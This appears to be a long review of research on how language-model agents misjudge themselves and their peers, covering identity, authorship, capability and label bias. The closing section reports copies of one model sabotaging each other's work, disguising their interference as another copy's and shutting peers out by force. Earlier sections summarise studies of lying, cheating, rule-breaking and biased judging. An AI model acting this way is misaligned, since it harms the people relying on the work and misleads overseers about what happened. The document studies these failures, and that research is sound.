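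There is less evidence about whether models act on a mistaken identity. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly" in its private reasoning, which at least shows that the wrong name entered its thinking. But neither sweep checked whether a model that calls itself Claude also behaves differently, for example by following Anthropic's published rules.

Most users never see what a model calls itself without a system prompt, because a product's system prompt usually supplies a name. A single line can be enough to change the answer. Gemini answered as Qwen when Smith and colleagues told it that it was Qwen. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, instead corrected the researchers' mistaken suggestions about who they were. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320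 trials, but never the exact model name. If Delta introduces itself as Claude, the coordinator can't be sure whether the name comes from Delta's training or its system prompt.

### Guessing which model wrote a text

A model may name itself correctly and still have very little information about other models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from eight developers. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 2,000 texts and answered two questions about each: whether it had written the text itself, and which of the ten models had.

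On the second question, the models were right between 10 and 11% of the time for both short and long texts, and random guessing would give 10%. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although the four models in those families had written only 40% of the texts.

It may seem odd that such lopsided guesses should score the same as random ones. Let *q*(*m*) be the share of guesses that name model *m*. If the guesses have nothing to do with who wrote the text, each guess is right a tenth of the time whichever model it names, because every model wrote a tenth of the texts. Overall accuracy is then

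Σ *q*(*m*) × 1/10 = 1/10,

however uneven *q* may be. A model that answered "GPT-4.1" a thousand times in a row would score exactly 10%. GPT-4.1 did in fact always claim its own texts, which looks like recognition until one sees how many texts by other models also went to GPT-4.1.

The models did no better on the yes-or-no question. Since only a tenth of the texts were its own, a model could score 90% by always answering no. The average score was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, and no model scored above 90%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok hardly ever claimed a text. GPT-5's reasoning in one case was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", so some of its denials reflect caution rather than a judgment about authorship. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, claimed nearly half of the texts.

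Bai and colleagues tested whether the models knew that the others existed. They asked each one "Who are you?" and then, for every model in the study, "What is" followed by its technical identifier, ten times each. All the models except GLM named their own family correctly every time, and GLM said it was Claude half the time. All ten recognised Claude and DeepSeek, and most recognised Gemini, GPT and Qwen, but few recognised GLM. The test was easy because an identifier such as "deepseek-chat-v3-0324" contains the family name. GLM was probably harder to recognise because its name is also the usual abbreviation for a generalized linear model in statistics. Still, the models knew enough about each other to have spread their guesses more widely than they did.

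Their reasoning suggests why they didn't. The four models that showed their reasoning often ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with those families. Some of the reasoning relied on nationality. GLM, itself a Chinese model, wrote that a Chinese model's English "might have certain stylistic patterns or limitations". The models also used parts of names as clues, such as taking "flash" in Gemini 2.5 Flash as a sign of speed over depth. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written that text, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

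GLM's case comes closest to a false belief with consequences. It often mistook itself for Claude, associated Claude with good writing, and claimed texts as its own largely because of their quality. Bai and colleagues suggest that these facts are connected. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, and they did not test the connection by correcting GLM about its name and asking again.

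### Good writing is weak evidence of a famous author

The models in that study may have been right that GPT and Claude write well. Their mistake was to infer the author from the quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four GPT and Claude models write a good essay 90% of the time and the other six models 60% of the time. The share of good essays that come from the four is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

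A reader with a perfectly fair view of quality should therefore expect half of the good essays to come from the less famous models.

The 97.7% figure needs some care for the same reason. In this example, each of the four has a 12.5% chance of having written a given good essay, and each of the others has about an 8.3% chance. A reader who has to name one author does best by always naming one of the four. A forced choice can therefore turn a slight preference into nearly unanimous guesses, so the share of guesses doesn't show how strongly the models held their view. The ranking in their reasoning is better evidence of a false belief. The accuracy is too, because guessing by fame should have beaten 10% by a wider margin if fame had been much of a guide to who wrote these texts.

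St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, showed models two texts, one of them the model's own, and asked which it had written. In separate trials, they asked which was better. The two sets of answers were closely correlated (*R*² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text), which means that models tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. Models identified their own text very well when the other writer was weaker, but did worse than chance when the other writer was stronger.

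This explains much of the disagreement in earlier research, where some teams found that models could recognise their own text and others found that they couldn't. A strong model seems good at recognising its own text when the other writers are weak. Models also scored higher when shown pairs of texts than when shown single texts. St. Amand and colleagues still found some real ability. They estimated how each model would do against a writer that people rated as its equal, so that quality was no clue to who wrote the text, and 21 of 23 model set-ups still scored above 50% in the most favourable format.

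Models can also consistently mistake two other models' code for each other's. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed a model two solutions to the same programming problem, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution one of them had written. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to tell Claude Opus 4.6 from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it identified Opus's code correctly only 7.8% of the time, while chance would give 50%. To score that far below chance, the judge must be able to tell the two styles apart but match them to the wrong models. When asked separately about Opus and Gemini, it swapped the two on 68.1% of the problems and identified both correctly on 7.0%.

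The docstring, a short description that programmers put at the top of a function, probably caused the error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in the same family as Opus, included one in 98% of its solutions, while Opus did so in 7 of 257. The judge attributed the solution with a docstring to Claude. It may have associated docstrings with Claude models in general, which fit Haiku but not Opus, or it may have assumed that the more polished code came from the more famous model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and other surface features, the judge's score for Opus rose to 39.2%, much nearer to chance. A coordinator could make the same kind of error about Delta by judging it on the habits of an earlier version.

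Models can sometimes do much better. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Claude identified which model had written pieces of political analysis with a macro F1 score of 70.4%, against 20% for chance, without any training for the task. Macro F1 accounts for both missed texts and false attributions, and gives each author equal weight. Claude was best at recognising its own work, finding 79.1% of it compared with 43.6% of Mistral's. Llama 3.3 70B scored only about 24% on the same task. The paper describes Claude as having trained on related data, which may have given it an advantage, but its result is still a reason not to assume that Bai and colleagues' ten models show the limit of what models can recognise.

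### Models that came out after the cutoff

In *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 wrongly denied its own existence in its reasoning: "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024 and its release date as 7 August 2025, so its training text contained no report of its launch.

Not knowing about recent releases does little harm unless a model also assumes that its training data runs up to the present. GPT-5 concluded that a release had not happened because it had never read about it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar error about the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3, which was trained on data up to 2024, without an internet connection. The model would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him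 of trickery. It apologised once it could look things up.

A model can correctly treat an unfamiliar name as a sign of its own ignorance. In a transcript hosted by the software company Opper, Claude Fable 5 did not recognise its own name on a list and concluded that the name probably belonged to a model released after its own training cutoff. It added that a model's knowledge typically ends before its own announcement. In the same conversation, Grok 4.6 called itself ChatGPT. A single transcript can't show how common either response is among 2026 models.

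Developers can encourage this in the system prompt. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* examined a prompt for Claude's chatbot that gives a cutoff date and tells the model that it often can't know whether claims about later events are true. Grok's prompt told it that its knowledge was continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff". A coordinator with Grok's instructions has less reason to doubt itself when it recalls nothing about Delta. Even the engineer may not know what a model could have learned, since some developers publish no cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives cutoff dates for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published one.

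### Estimates of ability

For a company that runs several agents, whether a peer can do the job matters more than its name. Most research on this asks models to predict their own success, and nearly all the errors are overestimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models were improving.

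Barkan and colleagues also looked at what overconfidence does to decisions. A model received nine job offers in a row. If it accepted a job it gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, so with a probability of success *p* its expected profit was

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

and it should have accepted only when *p* was above one half. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates, but because the estimates were too high, they took on too much. After several failures the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, carried on as before. A coordinator with the same fault would keep work for itself that it ought to hand to Delta.

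Models are also too optimistic about the work of their own copies. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 demanding software tasks to three leading models of the time. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each proposed code change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate by the reviewing copy | Tasks actually solved |
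|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers could read the patch and the surrounding code but could not run the tests. When the researchers told them to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, which a simple correction could also achieve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on patches that had failed, as they should, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

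Asking several models does not solve the problem. When the three models predicted success before starting work, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A coordinator that treats agreement among its agents as confirmation that Delta will succeed may only be seeing a bias they share.

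Kaddour and colleagues also compared how models rated their own patches with how they rated patches from another family. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, and Gemini's estimates were also higher for GPT's patches, by 19 points. Self-flattery therefore doesn't fully explain the gaps. GPT's patches were correct more often, 35% of the time against 22% for Gemini's, so part of each gap could reflect a real difference in quality. All the estimates were still too high.

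A more recent test found no favouritism. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five frontier models propose ideas for improving machine-learning systems and predict how much each idea would change the score. A model was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own ideas than the other four models were, and the margin of error included zero. The models did, however, underestimate how large the big changes would be. Whether a model favours itself seems to depend on the model and the kind of work.

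Training can improve how well a model judges its limits. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small models choose whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Before training, the models tried to solve too many problems themselves. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80 out of 1, and it remained as good at solving problems as before. When the same model was instead trained directly on the correct choices, its score fell to 0.41 and it kept only about 13% of its ability to solve the problems. A model whose abilities change during training is learning to describe its earlier abilities rather than its current ones.

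What a model is asked also affects how well its answers predict its performance. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' stated confidence was an inconsistent and overoptimistic predictor of success. On tasks that required a lot of reasoning, the models' estimates of how much effort a task would take predicted failure better.

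*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no sign that a model has knowledge of itself that other models can't get. The researchers trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict which questions each of them would answer correctly. Neither was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the general strength of the model making them. Based on that result, a capable coordinator with enough examples of Delta's work could judge Delta about as well as Delta could judge itself.

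### Predictions of conduct

Whether Delta would invent a test result is a question about its disposition, and models give surprisingly impersonal answers when asked such questions about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user who wrongly objects, and cheating on a task. It then asked each model to predict its own behaviour and scored the predictions by the correlation *r* between predicted and actual rates across situations. An *r* of 1 would mean that the model perfectly predicted which situations would bring out the behaviour, and 0 would mean that its predictions were unrelated to the actual rates.

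Given only a description of the situation, models scored +0.04 at predicting their own behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to +0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked a model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour about as well, at +0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at +0.35. Each model's predictions matched its own behaviour hardly any better than they matched other models' behaviour. The models seem to describe themselves using a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which they could have picked up from text about AI assistants. The leading models in the study predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones did.

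Models did answer differently about themselves in one respect, giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general. An engineer who wants an honest estimate of how often Delta cheats might therefore do better to ask Delta how often agents like it cheat.

Models can be wrong about even quite simple facts about their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked models whether a small change to a prompt would alter their answer. In one example, two models predicted that it would not, but the answer changed from 623 to 622. Training improved these predictions, but tests across different models suggested that it improved general knowledge of how models behave rather than self-knowledge.

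A general theory of AI assistants helps a coordinator predict some things about another model but not others. Blandfort and Pawar also predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of the others. This worked very well for predicting which subjects a model would find hard (*r* = +0.83), because models find much the same subjects hard. But it did not work at all for predicting which situations would lead an agent to break the rules of its job (−0.09), because the models differed most there. The charge against Delta concerns rule-breaking. A coordinator with no information about Delta except that it is an AI agent can make a decent guess about which tasks will give it trouble, but has almost nothing to go on about its honesty.

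A record of past conduct improves predictions. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured history from other situations, its predictions reached +0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 when given the same history and the name of the model it described. Delta's logs would therefore be more useful to the coordinator than Delta's own account of itself, although even with the history, the outside model's predictions were far from reliable.

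## How a peer's name or label changes whether it is trusted

The coordinator's opinion of Delta's reliability affects how it treats everything Delta reports. It can accept a message as settling a question when a trusted peer sends it, but disregard the same message from a peer it distrusts. A false belief about a peer can therefore cause mistakes on other subjects, such as whether code is ready to release.

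### From an opinion of a peer to a decision

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change a listener's mind. Take a yes-or-no question, and let *r* be the probability that a peer answers it correctly, whichever answer is true. If the peer says yes, then

odds of yes after the report = odds of yes before the report × *r*/(1 − *r*).

If the peer says no, the listener divides the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*) instead. With several peers who make their mistakes independently, the listener multiplies or divides once for each peer. A report from a peer with an *r* of 0.5 changes nothing because it is no better than a coin toss, and a yes from a peer with an *r* below 0.5 is evidence that the answer is no.

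Suppose the coordinator asks two peers, A and B, whether a code change is safe to release, and starts with even odds. A is right 80% of the time and B 60%. A says yes and B says no. The odds that the change is safe are then 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%.

Now suppose the coordinator has heard a rumour about A, so it thinks A is right only 55% of the time. It thinks B is right 90% of the time because B comes from a famous developer. The odds of yes become 1.22 ÷ 9, or about 0.14, and the probability falls to 12%. The coordinator rejects a change it should have released, although it understood both reports and combined them correctly.

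Over many such questions, a coordinator with a wrong opinion of its peers can do worse than one with no opinion. A and B disagree 44% of the time. A coordinator with accurate figures sides with A whenever they disagree, and is right 80% of the time overall. With the mistaken figures, it sides with B and is right 60% of the time. If it trusts both equally and tosses a coin whenever they disagree, it is right 70% of the time.

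*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies debates in which agents answer a question, read a peer's answer and then answer again. In its mathematical model, an agent has a score for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total score. Each response the agent reads, including its own earlier one, adds a weight to the score of the answer it supports. Suppose an agent's scores are 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If each response adds 1, the agent switches to its peer's answer with probability 3/7. If the peer's response adds 4 instead, that probability rises to 6/10. Researchers can measure the weight language models give a source even if the language models don't do this arithmetic themselves.

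Choi and colleagues used copies of one model as the agents in their main experiments, so no agent had any reason to trust a peer's answer over its own. But when copies of Qwen-32B disagreed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they adopted the peer's answer more often than they kept their own, with a difference of 0.608 between the two rates. The difference fell to 0.024 when the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose, so nearly all of it had come from the labels. Most of the models they tested favoured the peer's answer, though Mistral-7B favoured its own on a set of mathematics problems.

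### The same text under different names

Other researchers have kept a text fixed and changed only its stated source. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The same four models had written the statements. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person", a person of a given nationality or one of the four models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

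Germani and Spitale found that attributing a statement to a language model changed models' average agreement with it by less than one percentage point. Agreement fell by 0.85 points for Mistral and rose by 0.6 for o3-mini. Nationality had a larger effect. When statements were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

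A label naming an AI system could have the same effect. DeepSeek gave 50% to two similar Grok-written statements about Taiwan when it saw no source. It gave them 0%, again citing Chinese policy, when the prompt said that DeepSeek had written them. It seems to have compared the statements with its standard for what a model like itself should say. AI labels can therefore have large effects on particular texts even though their average effect is small.

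Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found the same pattern in three much newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models gave 10,944 ratings of the writing in four documents by Popov, shown under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Compared with a human name or no name, an AI name lowered the average score GPT gave by 0.09 points out of 10 and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. None of the models strongly favoured its own brand on average, but Claude scored one document 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, and another 0.75 points higher.

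In a second study, with 90 AI-written texts and 25,920 ratings, all three models scored texts labeled with AI names about 0.1 points lower than texts labeled with human names. For Claude, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was constant across texts, so adding a fixed amount to its scores would not correct them. The effect also depended on how the text reached the model. In one check, Claude's name raised a document's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude read it from an uploaded file.

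A brand name may affect a rating because of the brand's reputation or because the model recognises the name as its own. To separate these effects, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no brand names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's choices. Each set was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while who had actually chosen it made a difference of only 0.02 points.

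All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges raised their scores for work labelled "own" and lowered them for work labelled "foreign". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "foreign" work. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility.

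Small shifts matter most when a judge must choose between two similar candidates. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which the same language model wrote both summaries in each pair, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to "TradML". Adding the labels moved 29 to 51% of the probability, depending on the judge, towards the verdict they favoured.

The judges' explanations rarely reveal the label's influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges consistently preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin, but mentioned the label in no more than 2% of their explanations. To find out whether the coordinator marks down Delta's work because of Delta's name, an engineer should change the name and compare the scores, since the coordinator's stated reasons will probably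 not mention it.

### When several peers agree

A peer's label can also affect whether a model gives up a correct answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions from nine tasks, including comparing line lengths and answering science questions. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the peers had labels.

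| How the labels divided the group | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the rise for the model's own family and the fall for humans. When the rate was below 13.3%, the models may still have given the other group's answers some weight, but less than they gave to those of unlabelled peers. The lower rate does not mean that they treated the other group's choice of an answer as evidence that the answer was wrong.

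The formula suggests that agreement among models from one family should usually count for less than agreement among models from different families, not more, because models from one family are likely to share some mistakes with each other and with the model they are advising. Suppose seven peers give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 55% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.22⁷, or about 4. If they are copies that always make the same mistake, it multiplies the odds by only 1.22.

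Adding one peer who gave the correct answer did not reliably reduce errors. When that peer belonged to the other group and the wrong majority belonged to the model's own, the error rate rose from 16.7% (the average over the three kinds of label) to 21.4%. In the classic experiments on people that Soffer and colleagues adapted, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering halved the error rate with unlabelled peers to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

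Labels can also split a group whose members share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove, and ran each version 50 times. When agents could see each other's model family, they tended to side with agents from their own, although they gained nothing by it. Success fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 55% more tokens on average. Factions followed the visible labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent's was false. Factions also formed around colours.

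### Partners in games

Games with payoffs show whether a label changes what a model does as well as how it rates or answers. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game with 20 rounds. Each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. A player who contributes *C* points to a pool of *T* therefore ends the round with

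(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2.

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other does. But if both contribute everything, each ends with 16 points instead of 10. A player that knows its partner is an exact copy and will make the same choice therefore has a selfish reason to contribute.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to favour the common good, told it to favour its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. When both players had selfish instructions, the false label raised average contributions by 2 to 3.3 points per round, depending on the model. When both had cooperative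 instructions, it lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The models seldom discussed playing against themselves, so their reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

The results also depended on wording. When the instructions were rewritten and the models were no longer reminded of the partner's name each round or asked for their reasoning, no average changed by more than 1.3 points. In a third study, four copies of one model played together, so the label was true. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points *more* when told it was playing copies of itself, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. These experiments show that a partner's name can change a model's behaviour, but an engineer can't use them to predict the direction of the change.

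A partner's actual similarity matters more than its name. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models graded signals of how closely a partner's decisions resembled their own, and found that responses varied greatly between models. When models judged the resemblance themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated that reasoning as highly similar to their own. A model may therefore cooperate because it expects its partner to reason as it does, and that expectation could easily be wrong.

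Models' beliefs about AI opponents were more accurate in a different game. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to choose a number from 0 to 100, where the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone chooses 0. People usually choose higher numbers, often between 22 and 33. Each model played 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models and "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the median choice was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

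The 21 models were right to expect much lower guesses from AIs than from people. They guessed 5.4 on average against other AIs, so the winning number in a game among them would have been about 3.6, and the typical guess of 0 was slightly too low. Kim treats the change in guesses as a sign of self-awareness, but it could also simply reflect a mostly correct belief about how other models play.

### Preferences that need no label

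A model can favour some authors without any belief about who they are, because it prefers the way they write. Popov's second study tested this with unlabelled texts by models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Popov used only the ratings judges gave to other families' texts to estimate how strict each judge was and how well each family wrote, then used these estimates to predict how each judge would rate its own family's texts. GPT rated its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 0.55 points higher, while Claude rated its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

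Chae and colleagues found that AI judges did not favour their own sets of story ingredients when the sets were unlabelled. Seven of the ten judges did give their own sets higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points.

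Style is the most likely reason for the difference. Popov's judges read prose, while the judges in the other study read ready-made sentences that looked the same whichever model had picked them. This fits an explanation Chae and colleagues take from earlier work, that judges favour predictable text and usually find their own text predictable. That explanation doesn't account for Claude marking down its own family's prose. Chae and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Roytburg and colleagues, who traced about 90% of apparent self-preference to judges that couldn't tell which answer was better.

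The preference may extend to AI writing in general. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, which found that language models favour text written by language models. This is compatible with the finding that judges prefer answers labelled as human, because a model can favour the style of AI writing and still give a text a lower score when it is labelled as AI-written.

Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels influenced agents more than style did in their group games. Agents found messages from their own model family slightly more predictable, whatever the labels were. But they were inclined to adopt the votes of peers that shared their visible label, even when that label was false.

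Neither correcting a false belief about Delta nor hiding its name would remove a dislike of Delta's style. Rewriting every agent's answers in a common style might help. Chae and colleagues had a model that was not one of the judges do this for their research proposals.

### When a label is good evidence

The obvious defence of these models is that labels carry real information. Some systems are better than others, and a listener who cannot check an answer should consider where it came from. Even identical texts can deserve different scores if the reader can only judge them roughly. A common statistical rule for such cases is

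estimated quality = λ × (how good the text looks) + (1 − λ) × (the source's average quality),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the reader's ability to judge the text. A reviewer that can run Delta's code against a full set of tests has a λ close to 1 and should almost ignore Delta's name. One that can only skim the code should give the name more weight. A change in score when the name changes is therefore not an error in itself.

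Relying on a label is reasonable if the label is true, concerns the ability the task needs, and adds information the listener can't get from the answer. Many of the labels in these experiments fail at least one of these conditions. A randomly assigned colour, for example, is unrelated to accuracy. Soffer and colleagues also tested descriptions of the seven wrong peers. Models adopted the peers' answer 19.6% of the time when the peers were described as "safety-aligned", compared with 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned. Safety training has little to do with comparing the lengths of lines, and the models could not confirm the description.

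The "own" label in the story experiment was more plausible, but the judges' scores show that some of them used it wrongly. Without labels, Grok 4.3 gave its own sets an average of 3.68 and other models' sets 4.35. An estimate that accounted for this gap would have been lower for a set labeled as its own, but the label raised the score. The smaller of the two Qwen judges made the same mistake.

An engineer can test whether the coordinator makes a similar error about Delta by taking two measurements. The first is Delta's accuracy on a given kind of task, calculated from reports whose outcomes the engineer has checked. If 40 out of 50 reports were right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which rules out the 55% in the example. Fifty checked reports are therefore enough to expose an error of that size, provided they are typical of Delta's work.

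The other measurement is how accurate the coordinator thinks Delta is. The engineer can choose questions on which the coordinator starts at 50%, show it a bare "yes" from Delta and ask for a new probability. By Bayes' rule, a coordinator that moves to 55% is treating Delta as right 55% of the time. The press release for Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service idw, suggests a simpler check, which is to ask the same question with and without the source and treat a changed result as a likely bias. A changed result shows that the name affects the coordinator's judgment, but the engineer needs Delta's record to tell whether that effect is wrong. The coordinator could also learn that record by working with Delta, if it interprets what happens correctly.

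Without such a record, it may be safer to hide the names. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what they need to know about each other's abilities, and showing the model names only to the program that assigns work. Soffer and colleagues would also collect each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. In the example with A and B, hiding the names raises a misinformed coordinator's accuracy from 60 to 70%, but lowers a well-informed one's from 80 to 70%.

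## How agents misjudge each other while working together

An agent can form a false belief about a peer just by working alongside it, because it usually sees what the peer did but not why. If a peer overwrites its file, the agent can't tell from the file whether the peer was hostile, careless, or following different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents misjudged their peers even though nobody had told them anything false about one another.

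### Interference mistaken for sabotage

In one experiment, Anthropic started three copies of the same model, each on its own machine. It told each copy to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three copies could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

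With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively while protecting their own, and some disguised their interference as another copy's. The belief was false at first, because each copy was only doing what its user had asked, but it became more accurate as copies retaliated and began obstructing each other on purpose. After an hour, a copy would have had plenty of evidence of ill will but little sign of how the conflict began.

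Bayes' rule shows how little the first clash should have told them:

odds of hostility after the clash = odds of hostility before it × *P*(clash | hostile peer) / *P*(clash | peer with conflicting orders).

A hostile peer would almost certainly replace the copy's work, but so would a peer with orders to use another language. If both probabilities are 0.95, their ratio is 1, and seeing the work replaced doesn't change the odds that the peer is hostile. A copy that concluded it was under attack must have relied mostly on its prior assumptions. Asking the peer what it was trying to do would have given the copy better evidence, because a peer with conflicting orders would probably explain them and a saboteur probably wouldn't. Retaliating first spoils that evidence, since even a well-meaning peer may then defend itself.

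Copies of one model are likely to clash by accident because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of another experiment, Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, and 18 of them gave their branches (separate lines of work on shared code) the same name. An agent that found its branch name taken could easily suspect a peer of copying it or getting in its way.

The coordinator could misjudge Delta in the same way. Suppose a developer tells Delta to remove slow tests, and Delta deletes one that the coordinator has just written. If the coordinator sees that the test is gone but never saw the developer's message, it may conclude that Delta is hiding failures.

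### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one copy shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and by truce if all three agreed on how to settle the matter. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5, which was the most capable model Anthropic had trained at the time of its release, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

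The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 sound more peaceful than it was, because it describes only how runs ended. It includes runs in which one copy first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

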